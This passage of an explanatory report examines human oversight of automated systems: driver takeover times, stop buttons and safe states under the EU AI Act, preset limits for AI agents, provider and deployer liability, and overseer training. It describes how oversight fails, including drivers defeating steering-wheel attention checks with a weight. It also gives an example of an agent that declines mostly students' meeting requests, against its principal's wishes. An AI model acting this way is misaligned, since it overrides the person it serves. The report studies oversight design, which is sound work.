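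The other difficulty is that reviewers get no feedback on some of their mistakes. If a car drifts and the driver fails to react, the error and the lapse become obvious within seconds. A bank sees which borrowers default, but it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. A loan officer can therefore wrongly uphold the system's refusals for years without any sign of a mistake, and she can't learn from experience which ones to doubt. Employers who reject good applicants have the same problem.

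Unnecessary interventions also do more harm in desk decisions. A driver who brakes for a hazard that the car had already detected usually loses only a moment, so many false alarms are acceptable for each crash prevented. A reviewer who overrides a correct recommendation may deny someone a job or a loan that they should have had. The reviewer therefore needs to be better than the driver at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, as well as more attentive, and having several minutes helps only if the file contains information that would reveal the error.

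## Can a person stop the system in time?

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system, for instance with a "stop" button, so that it halts in a safe state. The European Commission's consolidated text sets no time limit. A stop button prevents harm only if someone presses it soon enough and stopping is safer than carrying on.

### What has to fit into the available time

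To stop a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and then act. The time these steps take must add up to less than the time to harm:

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time to harm

The time to harm ends at the last moment when acting still helps, which comes before the harm itself. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 167 metres in five seconds, but full braking has to begin about 1.7 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. A driver who first sees the obstacle 167 metres ahead therefore has about 3.3 seconds for all four steps.

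An alarm can help a person notice a problem sooner, and a clear display can help them understand it faster. A stop button shortens only the time it takes to act, so it does little for someone who has not yet noticed the problem.

### How quickly drivers respond to a warning

Most evidence on timing comes from experiments in which a car drives itself until it issues a takeover request, researchers' usual term for a transition demand. The experimenters then measure how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button.

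For *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator either to read a newspaper or to monitor the automation. There was no emergency, and the drivers could take back control when they were ready. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those reading a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. The researchers advised designers to plan for the whole range of drivers, not just the average.

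The slowest responses may overstate how long people need in an emergency, because the drivers had no reason to hurry. But Claims Journal (2017) reports that the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers knew another was coming soon. Someone who has been reading for an hour might well take longer to respond.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

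Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, mostly those with eight seconds or less before a collision, and 3.95 seconds when no collision was in prospect or they had at least 15 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds, while drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a warning they could hear or feel than to one they could only see.

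### The slow tail

Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends on the unusually slow responses, and an average of 2.72 seconds gives little information about those. They found a strong correlation (r = 0.82) between a group's average time and the spread of its times, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to produce more very slow responses.

Reaction times often fit a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values. If takeover times follow such a curve, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, half of drivers would respond within 2.4 seconds. About 6% would need more than five seconds and 1% more than seven. About 0.1%, or roughly 1,000 in a million takeovers, would need ten seconds or more.

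The slowest drivers on real roads probably take longer to react than these studies found. Some drivers in the experiments never reacted, and the researchers left them out of the averages. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and few covered drivers who were drunk or asleep. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and similarly concluded that a car that allows only the average takeover time gives a considerable share of drivers too little time. Researchers often test a "time budget" of seven seconds between the request to take over and the point where the automation reaches its limit, but recommended budgets range from five to 15 seconds.

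Liang and colleagues suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A longer budget is not always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

### Taking the wheel and regaining control

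In most of these experiments, a driver counts as having taken over once they touch the brake, but driving well again takes much longer. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at about 70 mph. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

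In both drives, the drivers took about ten seconds to begin steering actively. They then overcorrected, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. When the automation had switched off because they were looking away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds. It was steadier when the handover came at a regular time. These drivers had already taken part in two studies with the same simulator, so the equipment was not new to them.

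Drivers who respond quickly can also respond badly. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid the collision.

The table converts these times into distances at 120 km/h, a little faster than the 70 mph (113 km/h) simulated in two of the studies.

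| Event | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest driver, Eriksson and Stanton | 1.9 s | 63 m |
| Mean of the averages, Zhang and colleagues | 2.72 s | 91 m |
| Commonly tested time budget, Liang and colleagues | 7 s | 233 m |
| Minimum before an automatic stop, UN Regulation 157 | 10 s | 333 m |
| Slowest driver, Eriksson and Stanton | 25.7 s | 857 m |
| Steering settles, Merat and colleagues | 35–40 s | 1,170–1,330 m |

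UN Regulation 157 is the international rule for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. After a transition demand, the driver normally has at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself. That is almost four times the average takeover time, but less than half of what the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed.

The regulation allows for drivers who do not respond in time. The car keeps driving during the ten seconds, and if nobody takes over, it brakes to a standstill. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, a firm but not extreme rate, would take another eight seconds and 139 metres, so the car would cover about 470 metres between the demand and the standstill. That is too far for a hazard that the sensors first detect 200 metres ahead, so the car has to deal with it without the driver. A Level 2 driver in the same position has no guaranteed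 warning and cannot count on the car to stop.

### Failures that come without a warning

A takeover request alerts the driver to take control, but in a silent failure the driver must notice the problem without an alert. Research on takeovers mostly concerns the easier case, where there is a request. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without one.

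In experiments that compared takeovers with and without a takeover request, the request shortened the average takeover time by 0.58 seconds. This probably understates the value of a warning, because timing without a request started at a visible event, such as a blocked lane appearing ahead, and the average excluded drivers who never responded. A system can fail silently with no visible event, and then there is no limit on how long a driver may take to notice. Drivers may also fail to respond to a visible hazard. The San Antonio driver had a clear view of the stationary Honda for about 12 seconds and did nothing.

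A takeover warning can come too late to be of much use. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests of two cars, one of which prompted the driver to take over only 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane and the other only 0.47 seconds before. Few of the drivers in the experiments above could have responded in that time.

Article 14 does not expressly require an AI system to warn its overseer of an error. Even if it did, the system could warn only of the problems it detects. A credit-scoring system that has confused two applicants with the same name will usually report nothing unusual. The errors that most need a person are therefore likely to come without a warning, and experiments on drivers who were warned give too optimistic a picture of how people would respond to them.

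### Slow, medium and fast systems

The same condition applies to AI systems outside cars, but the time to harm can vary from days to less than a second.

If a bank sends its credit refusals the next morning, an officer has hours to withdraw a wrong one, provided she notices it. Slow detection still matters when a fault affects many cases. In the earlier example, the system gets 50 of its 1,000 daily decisions wrong. If those errors share a cause and the monitor takes five working days to identify it, 250 people will have received a wrong decision before she stops the system. The bank can still reopen their cases, whereas the harm from a crash can rarely be undone.

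In an industrial process, a person may have minutes to stop the system. If an AI system sets the chemical dose at a waterworks, for example, a wrong dose might reach the first homes after 30 minutes. An operator who checks the readings every 15 minutes may take that long to notice the error. If she then needs ten minutes to find the cause, decide what to do and close the valve, she has five minutes to spare. If the same operator checks only every half hour, she may be ten minutes too late. An alarm would alert her within seconds, but only to faults that show up in the readings it covers.

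AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps using other software, can act far too fast for a person to stop them in time. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a second and records each in 12 words. One minute of work produces 7,200 words, which take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. In that time the agent takes another 18,000 actions. If one of them deletes a customer's records, the overseer will read about it only afterward and can at best prevent further deletions.

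Some agents work slowly enough for a person to check, but checking may defeat their purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a professor who leads a research group. If she approved every reply, she would lose most of the time the agent was meant to save.

In one example, an agent declines meetings on a professor's behalf for sensible reasons, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, however, most of the requests it declines come from students who want supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. The professor would object to this pattern, but no single refusal is clearly wrong. Even if she had read every message, she would have had no obvious moment to press a stop button.

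### When stopping is itself dangerous

A stop button is useful only if the system can stop in a safe state. A car parked on the hard shoulder is reasonably safe, but one standing in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. Both Ford crashes the NTSB investigated involved a stationary car in the road.

Even so, stopping may be the better choice. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites two studies which found that, in some situations, drivers could rarely regain stable control. Both recommended that the car stop automatically without asking the driver. Whether this is safer depends on where the car can stop and what is following it.

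Stopping software can also cause harm. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, and it deletes each record from the old one before writing it to the new one, an interruption between the two steps loses the record. A safe stop would let it finish the current record first. Similarly, a welfare office that switches off a faulty payment system may leave people without money for food, unless staff can pay them another way. The safe state depends on what the system is doing at the time, and an overseer cannot work it out in a few seconds, so the provider or the deployer has to prepare it beforehand.

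Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act allows a "similar procedure" in place of a stop button, and it covers intervening in a system as well as interrupting it. A waterworks operator might therefore fix the chemical dose at yesterday's level, and a bank might send all refusals to its staff while the system continues to approve loans.

People also take longer to decide when stopping the system is disruptive. An operator who would shut down a factory for a day has good reason to wait until she is sure, because most alarms may be false, but confirming the fault leaves her less time to prevent harm. If a stop causes little disruption and can be reversed, she can act on weaker evidence, so even a slow person can stop the system in time.

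### Setting limits in advance

If a person cannot complete the four steps before harm occurs, they can do some of the work before the system starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight, in contrast to reactive oversight, in which a person responds to what the system does as it happens or afterwards.

Baum and colleagues start from a theory by Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automated machines. He divided the supervisor's work into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Baum and colleagues argue that monitoring becomes less feasible as machines become more autonomous, so more of the supervisor's effort should go into planning and teaching beforehand and into learning afterwards.

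Under one proposal, the person responsible for an agent would write a "normative agenda", a documented set of conditions under which it may act. The agenda states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. A professor's agenda, for example, might forbid the agent to send anyone an unpublished manuscript and require it to ask her before refusing a student. Afterwards she would inspect what the agent had done and revise the agenda.

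Technical controls then have to enforce the limits. Developers can train the agent to respect them, build restrictions into its decision-making, or confine it from outside, for example by blocking its access to certain files. Baum and colleagues call an agenda that no such control can enforce "articulated intent without operative anticipatory oversight". A professor who only asks the agent to keep manuscripts confidential has less protection than one who also denies it access to them.

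Deciding in advance how a system should respond largely solves the timing problem for errors that someone has foreseen. If a company limits its payment agent to €1,000 per transfer, the software can block a larger transfer in milliseconds, because a person has already understood the problem and decided how to handle it. UN Regulation 157 similarly sets out in advance what a car should do if the driver does not respond.

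The approach is weaker against unforeseen errors. The professor might not think of protecting her students until she had seen a week of refusals. Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda can be complete, so they want people to revise it repeatedly. But revision comes after the first harm, so it suits meetings better than chemical plants. Their argument is philosophical and relies on examples, and it does not show how well ordinary users would write such agendas.

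An agent that stops and asks a human to decide also creates a takeover problem, similar to a car's transition demand, because the person may have paid no attention for hours. The agent has a considerable advantage in that it can often wait for an answer, while a car at 120 km/h cannot. It loses this advantage if waiting causes harm, or if it asks so often that the person approves every request without reading it.

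Baum and colleagues think their approach is arguably in line with Article 14. The article gives them some support, since it lets providers build oversight measures into a system before selling it. But it also requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, and preset limits alone do not give anyone that ability. Baum and colleagues' agenda keeps reactive oversight and specifies when a person must step in. A provider of a very fast agent could reasonably argue for relying mainly on preset limits, but it would still have to show that the person who steps in has enough time.

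## Who must make oversight work, the builder or the user?

An overseer's chance of catching an error in time depends on how fast the system acts, which the provider decides, and on how many cases she handles, which the deployer decides. The EU AI Act divides responsibility for making oversight work between them.

### How the AI Act splits the job

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and under Article 13 it must also give the deployer instructions covering the system's capabilities and limits, its accuracy and the oversight measures the provider has chosen. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026), a paper on the vocabulary people use for AI agents, notes that Article 13 also calls for technical measures that let deployers interpret the output. The paper argues that an agent's own explanation meets this requirement poorly because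 the agent produces it after the fact, and that independent records of the agent's actions are better evidence.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system in use, tell the provider about problems, and suspend use if the system appears to pose a risk.

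Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet Article 14 itself. Artificial Impact's newsletter article *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* warns firms to check Article 25 if they have fine-tuned a vendor's model (trained it further on their own data) or sold it under their own brand. Such a firm carries both sets of duties but may know much less about the model than the company that built it.

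### The result that nobody has to measure

Suppose a provider tests its credit-scoring tool with loan officers who spend six minutes on each file and catch 60% of the tool's errors. A bank buys the tool and gives its officers 72 seconds per file, who then catch 15% of the errors. The provider built an interface that worked in its tests, and the bank assigned trained officers with the authority to override the tool. Each can blame the other, because the provider can't see how the bank runs its office and the bank can't redesign the interface.

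The Act obliges the provider to collect data on the system's performance after sale, and the deployer to monitor its operation. Neither duty clearly covers how many of the system's errors the bank's officers catch, and a tool can perform as specified while officers miss most of its errors. Under Laux and Ruschemeier's strict reading of Article 14, the provider would have to find out whether its oversight measures worked, but it could hardly do so without the bank's data. The bank has reasons not to measure the detection rate, because a result of 15% would be evidence against it and giving officers six minutes per file would take five times as many working hours.

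| What affects oversight | Who controls it | Duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, warnings, speed of the system | Provider | Provider (Article 14) |
| Instructions and stated limits | Provider | Provider (Article 13) |
| Choice, training and authority of overseers | Deployer | Deployer (Article 26) |
| Caseload and time per case | Deployer | At most implied by "necessary support" (Article 26) |
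| The overseers' detection rate | Both | None stated |

Laux and Ruschemeier find a similar mismatch in the rules on automation bias, where the duty falls on the provider although the deployer controls several of the causes. They trace this to EU product-safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the product. While drafting the Act, legislators discussed moving a significant part of oversight to users, but the final Article 14 does not.

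Deployers can address automation bias in ways that providers cannot, by reducing workloads, teaching staff about the bias, testing people's susceptibility before choosing them as overseers, and making teams more diverse. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose reading Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the "training" and "support" a deployer owes its overseers include help with automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. They consider this interpretation plausible, although Article 26 never mentions the bias.

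The division also affects where people take their complaints. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that under the GDPR the deployer is normally solely responsible for the personal data it processes with the system, because a company that only supplies the software has no influence on that processing. An applicant with a data-protection complaint will therefore deal with the bank, even if the supplier's confusing screen caused the mistake.

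Regulating only the firms further down the supply chain may make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and specialist firms that adapt it to their own fields. In one worked example, a weak safety minimum that binds only the specialists leaves the product less safe than no rule would in two of three fields, plausibly because the company does less when the law obliges others to reach the minimum. However, the specialists adapt the technology, so they are more like providers than like a bank that only uses it. The result also depends on the preferences assumed in the paper.

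### How courts came to look at the car as well as the driver

Manufacturers of Level 2 cars have relied on a simpler division: they write the warnings, and the driver is solely responsible for keeping watch. NHTSA rejected that division when it treated drivers' foreseeable inattention as partly a product fault. Robertson (2024) argues in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that the division is also unfair and probably misdescribes US liability law.

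In most US states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk at an acceptable cost. Robertson, a law professor, expects the outcome of Level 2 disputes to depend on how well the car deals with drivers' tendency to lose attention. Differences between manufacturers can serve as evidence. She cites a Consumer Reports study in which some systems kept working when the driver covered the monitoring camera and others did not. Drivers could defeat Tesla's steering-wheel sensor with a small weight, and one company sold such a device as the "Autopilot Buddy". NHTSA told the company to stop selling it in June 2018, but Amazon still carried versions more than three years later.

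Robertson thinks a warning to stay attentive is probably inadequate, because people often cannot do so. The Restatement, an influential summary of US law, requires a safer design where a warning would leave a significant risk, for example because users are likely to be inattentive. She also appeals to the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A manufacturer can improve the monitoring in thousands of cars with one software update, while each driver can only try to stay attentive.

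Manufacturers can reply that the systems may make driving safer overall. Robertson quotes an industry observer's hypothetical in which 90% of drivers supervise the car well and become 50% safer, while the other 10% become twice as dangerous. Crashes would fall by 35%, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65. She thinks a court would be unlikely to find the design defective if the manufacturer could show such a gain, although the court might still fault the warnings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found no such gain in the older cars it studied.

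A Miami jury divided the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla* in August 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 when he dropped his phone. While he bent down to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV, and only Angulo survived.

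The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) case page, last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

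Several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla that July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible and because Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, joined by Alabama and Georgia, wants judgment for Tesla or at least a cap on punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. With $42.6 million in compensatory damages, the cap would be about $128 million.

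The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies object to any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agreed, victims might find it harder to prove a design was defective by pointing to one rival's better driver monitoring.

One jury's verdict on one crash is weak evidence of how courts will divide blame in general, and this driver was searching the floor for a phone. But the jurors could weigh his lapse and the manufacturer's conduct together. The AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, so an authority has no obvious occasion to weigh their conduct together.

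### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, even if they had little control over the outcome. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, finds moral crumple zones in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the Chernobyl accident.

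Elish's explanation for aviation is that regulators certify the autopilot but not how it and the pilots work together. If the autopilot does everything its certificate requires, the only failure anyone can identify is the pilot's. The same could happen under the AI Act if the provider's interface has passed its assessment and nobody has measured how officers perform with it. An officer's failure to catch an error would then be the only failure on record.

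According to an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, laws such as the AI Act require oversight without ensuring the capacity for it. That is a little harsh on Article 14, which does list capabilities, but the criticism is fair in that Article 14 includes no test for them.

There is still a good argument for naming a responsible person. *No One to Blame* (2026) points out that an AI system cannot feel a punishment or learn from one, and quotes an AI engineer who found it difficult "to point the finger at someone". Without a named person, a rejected applicant may hear only that the system decided. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) suggests that institutions identify which decisions need someone who can give reasons for them, take responsibility for the result, answer objections and correct mistakes.

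None of those tasks requires the person to pay for the harm. A loan officer can explain a refusal and reopen the case while the bank pays any compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign blame for AI failures, notes that US law makes an employer responsible for an employee's entire share of the liability. The loan officer is therefore better protected than a motorist such as McGee, who has no employer to take on his liability. She could still lose her job or her reputation.

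A human overseer needs enough power over the outcome to justify giving them the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, allows organisations to divide oversight among individuals, layers of management and other organisations. That leaves less responsibility with the person nearest the machine, but a victim may find nobody answerable unless someone has the job of handling complaints.

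### Who pays in Europe

The European Commission once planned a separate law on civil claims over AI, the AI Liability Directive. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that it would have adapted court procedure to the difficulty of proving what an AI system did. The Commission dropped the directive from its work programme on 11 February 2025 and has proposed no successor. Someone harmed by a deployer's careless oversight therefore depends mainly on national law, which usually requires proof of fault, or on the GDPR if the deployer broke its rules on personal data.

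Victims will have a stronger claim against the builder under the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products released after that date. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) explains that the directive counts software and AI systems as products and that the victim need not prove the producer was at fault. The victim still has to show a defect that caused the harm, but according to Bauer the directive obliges companies to disclose evidence. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume the defect or the causal link, though the company can rebut that presumption.

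The directive also presumes a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a breach of it might therefore help an injured person prove a defect. Another party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective AI system misreads a scan and a doctor fails to notice, the injured patient could in principle claim the full loss from the system's maker, which might then try to recover part of it from the hospital.

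The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It will therefore do little for someone whom a bank or employer wrongly rejects on an AI system's advice, a risk that many Annex III uses carry. That person's claim will usually be against the deployer, under data-protection, discrimination or ordinary national law. European law puts the stricter liability on the builder mainly for physical harm, and leaves the user responsible for most bad decisions.

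### Would heavier penalties make overseers check?

Making overseers pay for the errors they miss might lead them to check more carefully, but economists' models suggest that this works badly when errors are rare.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who reviews an AI assistant's output. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which detects an error with probability q(e), so the final output is wrong with probability p × (1 − q(e)). Each additional unit of effort is more burdensome to the worker than the last. If pay depends only on the accuracy the employer observes, the cost of keeping the worker's effort above zero grows without limit as the AI improves.

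A simplified version shows why. Suppose that checking a file costs an officer the equivalent of €2 in effort and reveals 60% of errors. She gains from checking only if the reward for catching an error, multiplied by 0.6 and by the probability that the system is wrong, exceeds €2. The reward must therefore exceed about €33 if the system is wrong 10% of the time, €333 at 1% and €3,333 at 0.1%. The model is about pay, but the same arithmetic applies to a fine for each missed error, even if every missed error is discovered. As errors become rarer, the required fine soon exceeds what an employee could pay, and raising it beyond that point adds no incentive.

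Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

A fine for missed errors alone can also make an overseer reject too much. If 2% of outputs are wrong, there are 49 correct ones for each error. Once a missed error costs her more than 49 times as much as a wrongful rejection, rejecting everything unread is cheaper than approving everything unread. Her employer could fine her for wrongful rejections too, but some would never be discovered.

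De Chiara and colleagues examine whether the user or the developer should be liable. In their model, an expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that harms a client if circumstances turn out badly. An AI system gives advice that is always right when the system is reliable and right half the time when it is hallucinating, so a system that is reliable 80% of the time gives the right advice 90% of the time. The expert can pay for an imperfect check of the advice. She wants to avoid harm even if someone else is liable. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the expert cannot see how much it has invested.

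Making the expert liable encourages her to use the AI sensibly and check its advice, but the developer invests in accuracy only if it may be held liable. The economists find that the expert should be liable only when checking is critical and liability gets her to check. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking, the developer should be liable. Before that point, better technology can do harm because the expert may stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Improving people's ability to supervise can also make the system less accurate, since the developer may invest less.

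The expert in this model decides for herself whether to use the AI, and checking it takes no more effort when she is tired or has more files to review. She is more like a self-employed professional or a deployer than a loan officer using the bank's software. Fining the loan officer cannot improve the bank's choice of system or give her more time, so the argument for making the loan officer personally liable is weaker still.

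Heavy penalties may be more useful when a company bears them. Bauer models a firm that sells AI-produced work and promises that a capable human can step in. Clients cannot see whether this is true, so the firm can prove it only by pledging to pay if the work fails. If clients can prove only half of the failures in court, the pledge must be at least twice the job's value to compensate them on average. The firm must also be able to pay it, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

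In this model, the failure occurs because the limit on penalties is too low. If courts enforce no more than the actual loss, a pledge cannot distinguish a firm with real human capability from one without it, unless proof is certain. Bauer assumes that courts will enforce larger sums if they accept that keeping a capable human available is a legitimate interest, but he knows of no court that has ruled on this. He also runs a compliance firm, and his figures are calibrated, not estimated from data. The problem he starts from does not depend on these assumptions, because a regulator can see that a bank has appointed and trained an overseer but not whether she would catch an error.

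## Does training make human overseers effective?

A regulator can easily check whether a bank has trained its overseers, but not whether the training helps them catch errors. Researchers have tested the effects of training on drivers, doctors and volunteers in simulated cockpits and control rooms. Their results suggest that training improves people's knowledge more reliably than their behavior.

### The duties in Articles 4 and 26

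Article 4 of the AI Act concerns "AI literacy", meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. It has applied since February 2025 and binds providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It covers their staff and anyone else who operates or uses the systems on their behalf, such as a contractor who screens CVs for a bank.

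The Digital Omnibus softened the AI Act's AI literacy duty. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since 27 July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and the Act now states that they need not guarantee any individual a specific level (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

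The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would have gone further and replaced the AI literacy duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the final version as an "obligation of means", under which an organisation has to make an effort but does not breach the article merely because an employee still knows little. Before the amendment, the Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* warned that simply asking staff to read a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient". An employer could now argue more easily that doing so supports literacy.

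Article 26 is stricter but narrower. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who "have" the necessary training, so an employer's good intentions are not enough. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended Act, shows that the omnibus left this wording unchanged. The Act does not say what training is necessary, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a bank could plausibly choose a half-hour video or a week of supervised practice.

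Training mainly aims to ensure that overseers know where the system tends to fail, trust it about as much as it deserves ("calibrated trust"), have practised stepping in, and resist automation bias.

### Knowledge of the system's limits

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, tested whether drivers who learn more about driver assistance also use it better. They divided 60 drivers into three groups. All three learned what the systems did, how to switch them on and off, and when they became unreliable. One group also answered questions and received feedback, and another learned about drivers' weaknesses, such as distraction and over-trust.

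Knowledge improved in every group, and most in the group that received feedback. The drivers then used the systems in a simulator, where they had to take over whenever conditions exceeded the systems' limits. All three groups made the right decision about 70% of the time, with no significant difference between them. In a second experiment, 60 other drivers learned from videos or in a real car. The in-car lessons improved knowledge more, but again no type of training led to significantly better decisions about switching the systems off.

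The results for particular situations in the first experiment varied widely.

| Situation | Right response | Drivers who got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | Take over | 98% |
| Change of speed limit | Take over | 92% |
| Sharp curve | Take over | 73% |
| Faded lane lines | Take over | 48% |
| Dark tunnel | Take over | 43% |
| Lane keeping within its limits | Leave it on | 78% |
| Motorway curve within the system's limits | Leave it on | 58% |

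Drivers did best when the road required their attention and worst when the only problem was with the system. They also often intervened unnecessarily. On the motorway curve, 42% responded wrongly even though the system could handle it.

The experiments do not show that training is useless, because every driver received some. Each group had 20 or fewer drivers, so the researchers could also have missed a modest benefit. The simulated systems never failed, and a few drivers said they had left them on because nothing seemed wrong. On a real road, an attentive driver might safely do the same. In the first experiment, the group taught about drivers' weaknesses also kept a steadier position in the lane.

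Earlier studies agree that instruction improves understanding but disagree about its effect on behaviour. In *User Education in Automated Driving* (2019), Forster and colleagues found that both an owner's manual and an interactive tutorial improved people's understanding of the system and their ratings as users of it. Zhang, Kim and Brennan review one study in which drivers used Level 2 better after practising in a real car than after a manual or a video, and another in which information from owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over.

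Most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction in using these systems and learn mainly by trial and error, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, a notice about research by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity. An employer, by contrast, can make a course compulsory.

### Trust and the lessons of experience

What overseers experience after a short lesson can outweigh it. In a Japanese simulator experiment, 55 drivers new to Level 2 received a briefing of about five minutes. One group heard only the basics, another learned how the system worked, and a third learned mainly about its limits. Trust rose significantly over the session, and the type of briefing made no significant difference. Among drivers who had learned about the limits, average trust rose from 52 to 72 on a 100-point scale. Drivers whose trust grew more also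 reported more mind-wandering.

The briefings had some effect. Drivers who had learned how the system worked checked its display more. They also responded faster to an emergency than those who had learned about the system's limits, but no faster than those who had heard only the basics.

Drivers may also forget what they learn about a system's limits. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) followed 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control through ten drives over two months. The drivers' understanding generally became more accurate, but they tended to forget limits they had not experienced.

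The same could happen at a desk. Suppose a loan officer sees five errors in 50 practice cases, a rate of 10%. She then reviews 1,000 real files at 400 a day and notices no errors. If she simply averages everything she has seen, her estimate of the error rate falls to about 0.5% in two and a half days, even if she missed several errors.

Drivers can also learn the wrong idea of supervision from experience. Fleet Management Weekly's *Drivers Quickly Learn to Skirt Limits Set by Partial Automation Systems* reports a month-long study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which some drivers did other things at the wheel while still satisfying the car's attention checks. The IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that drivers trained to think paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

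### Practice with a system that fails

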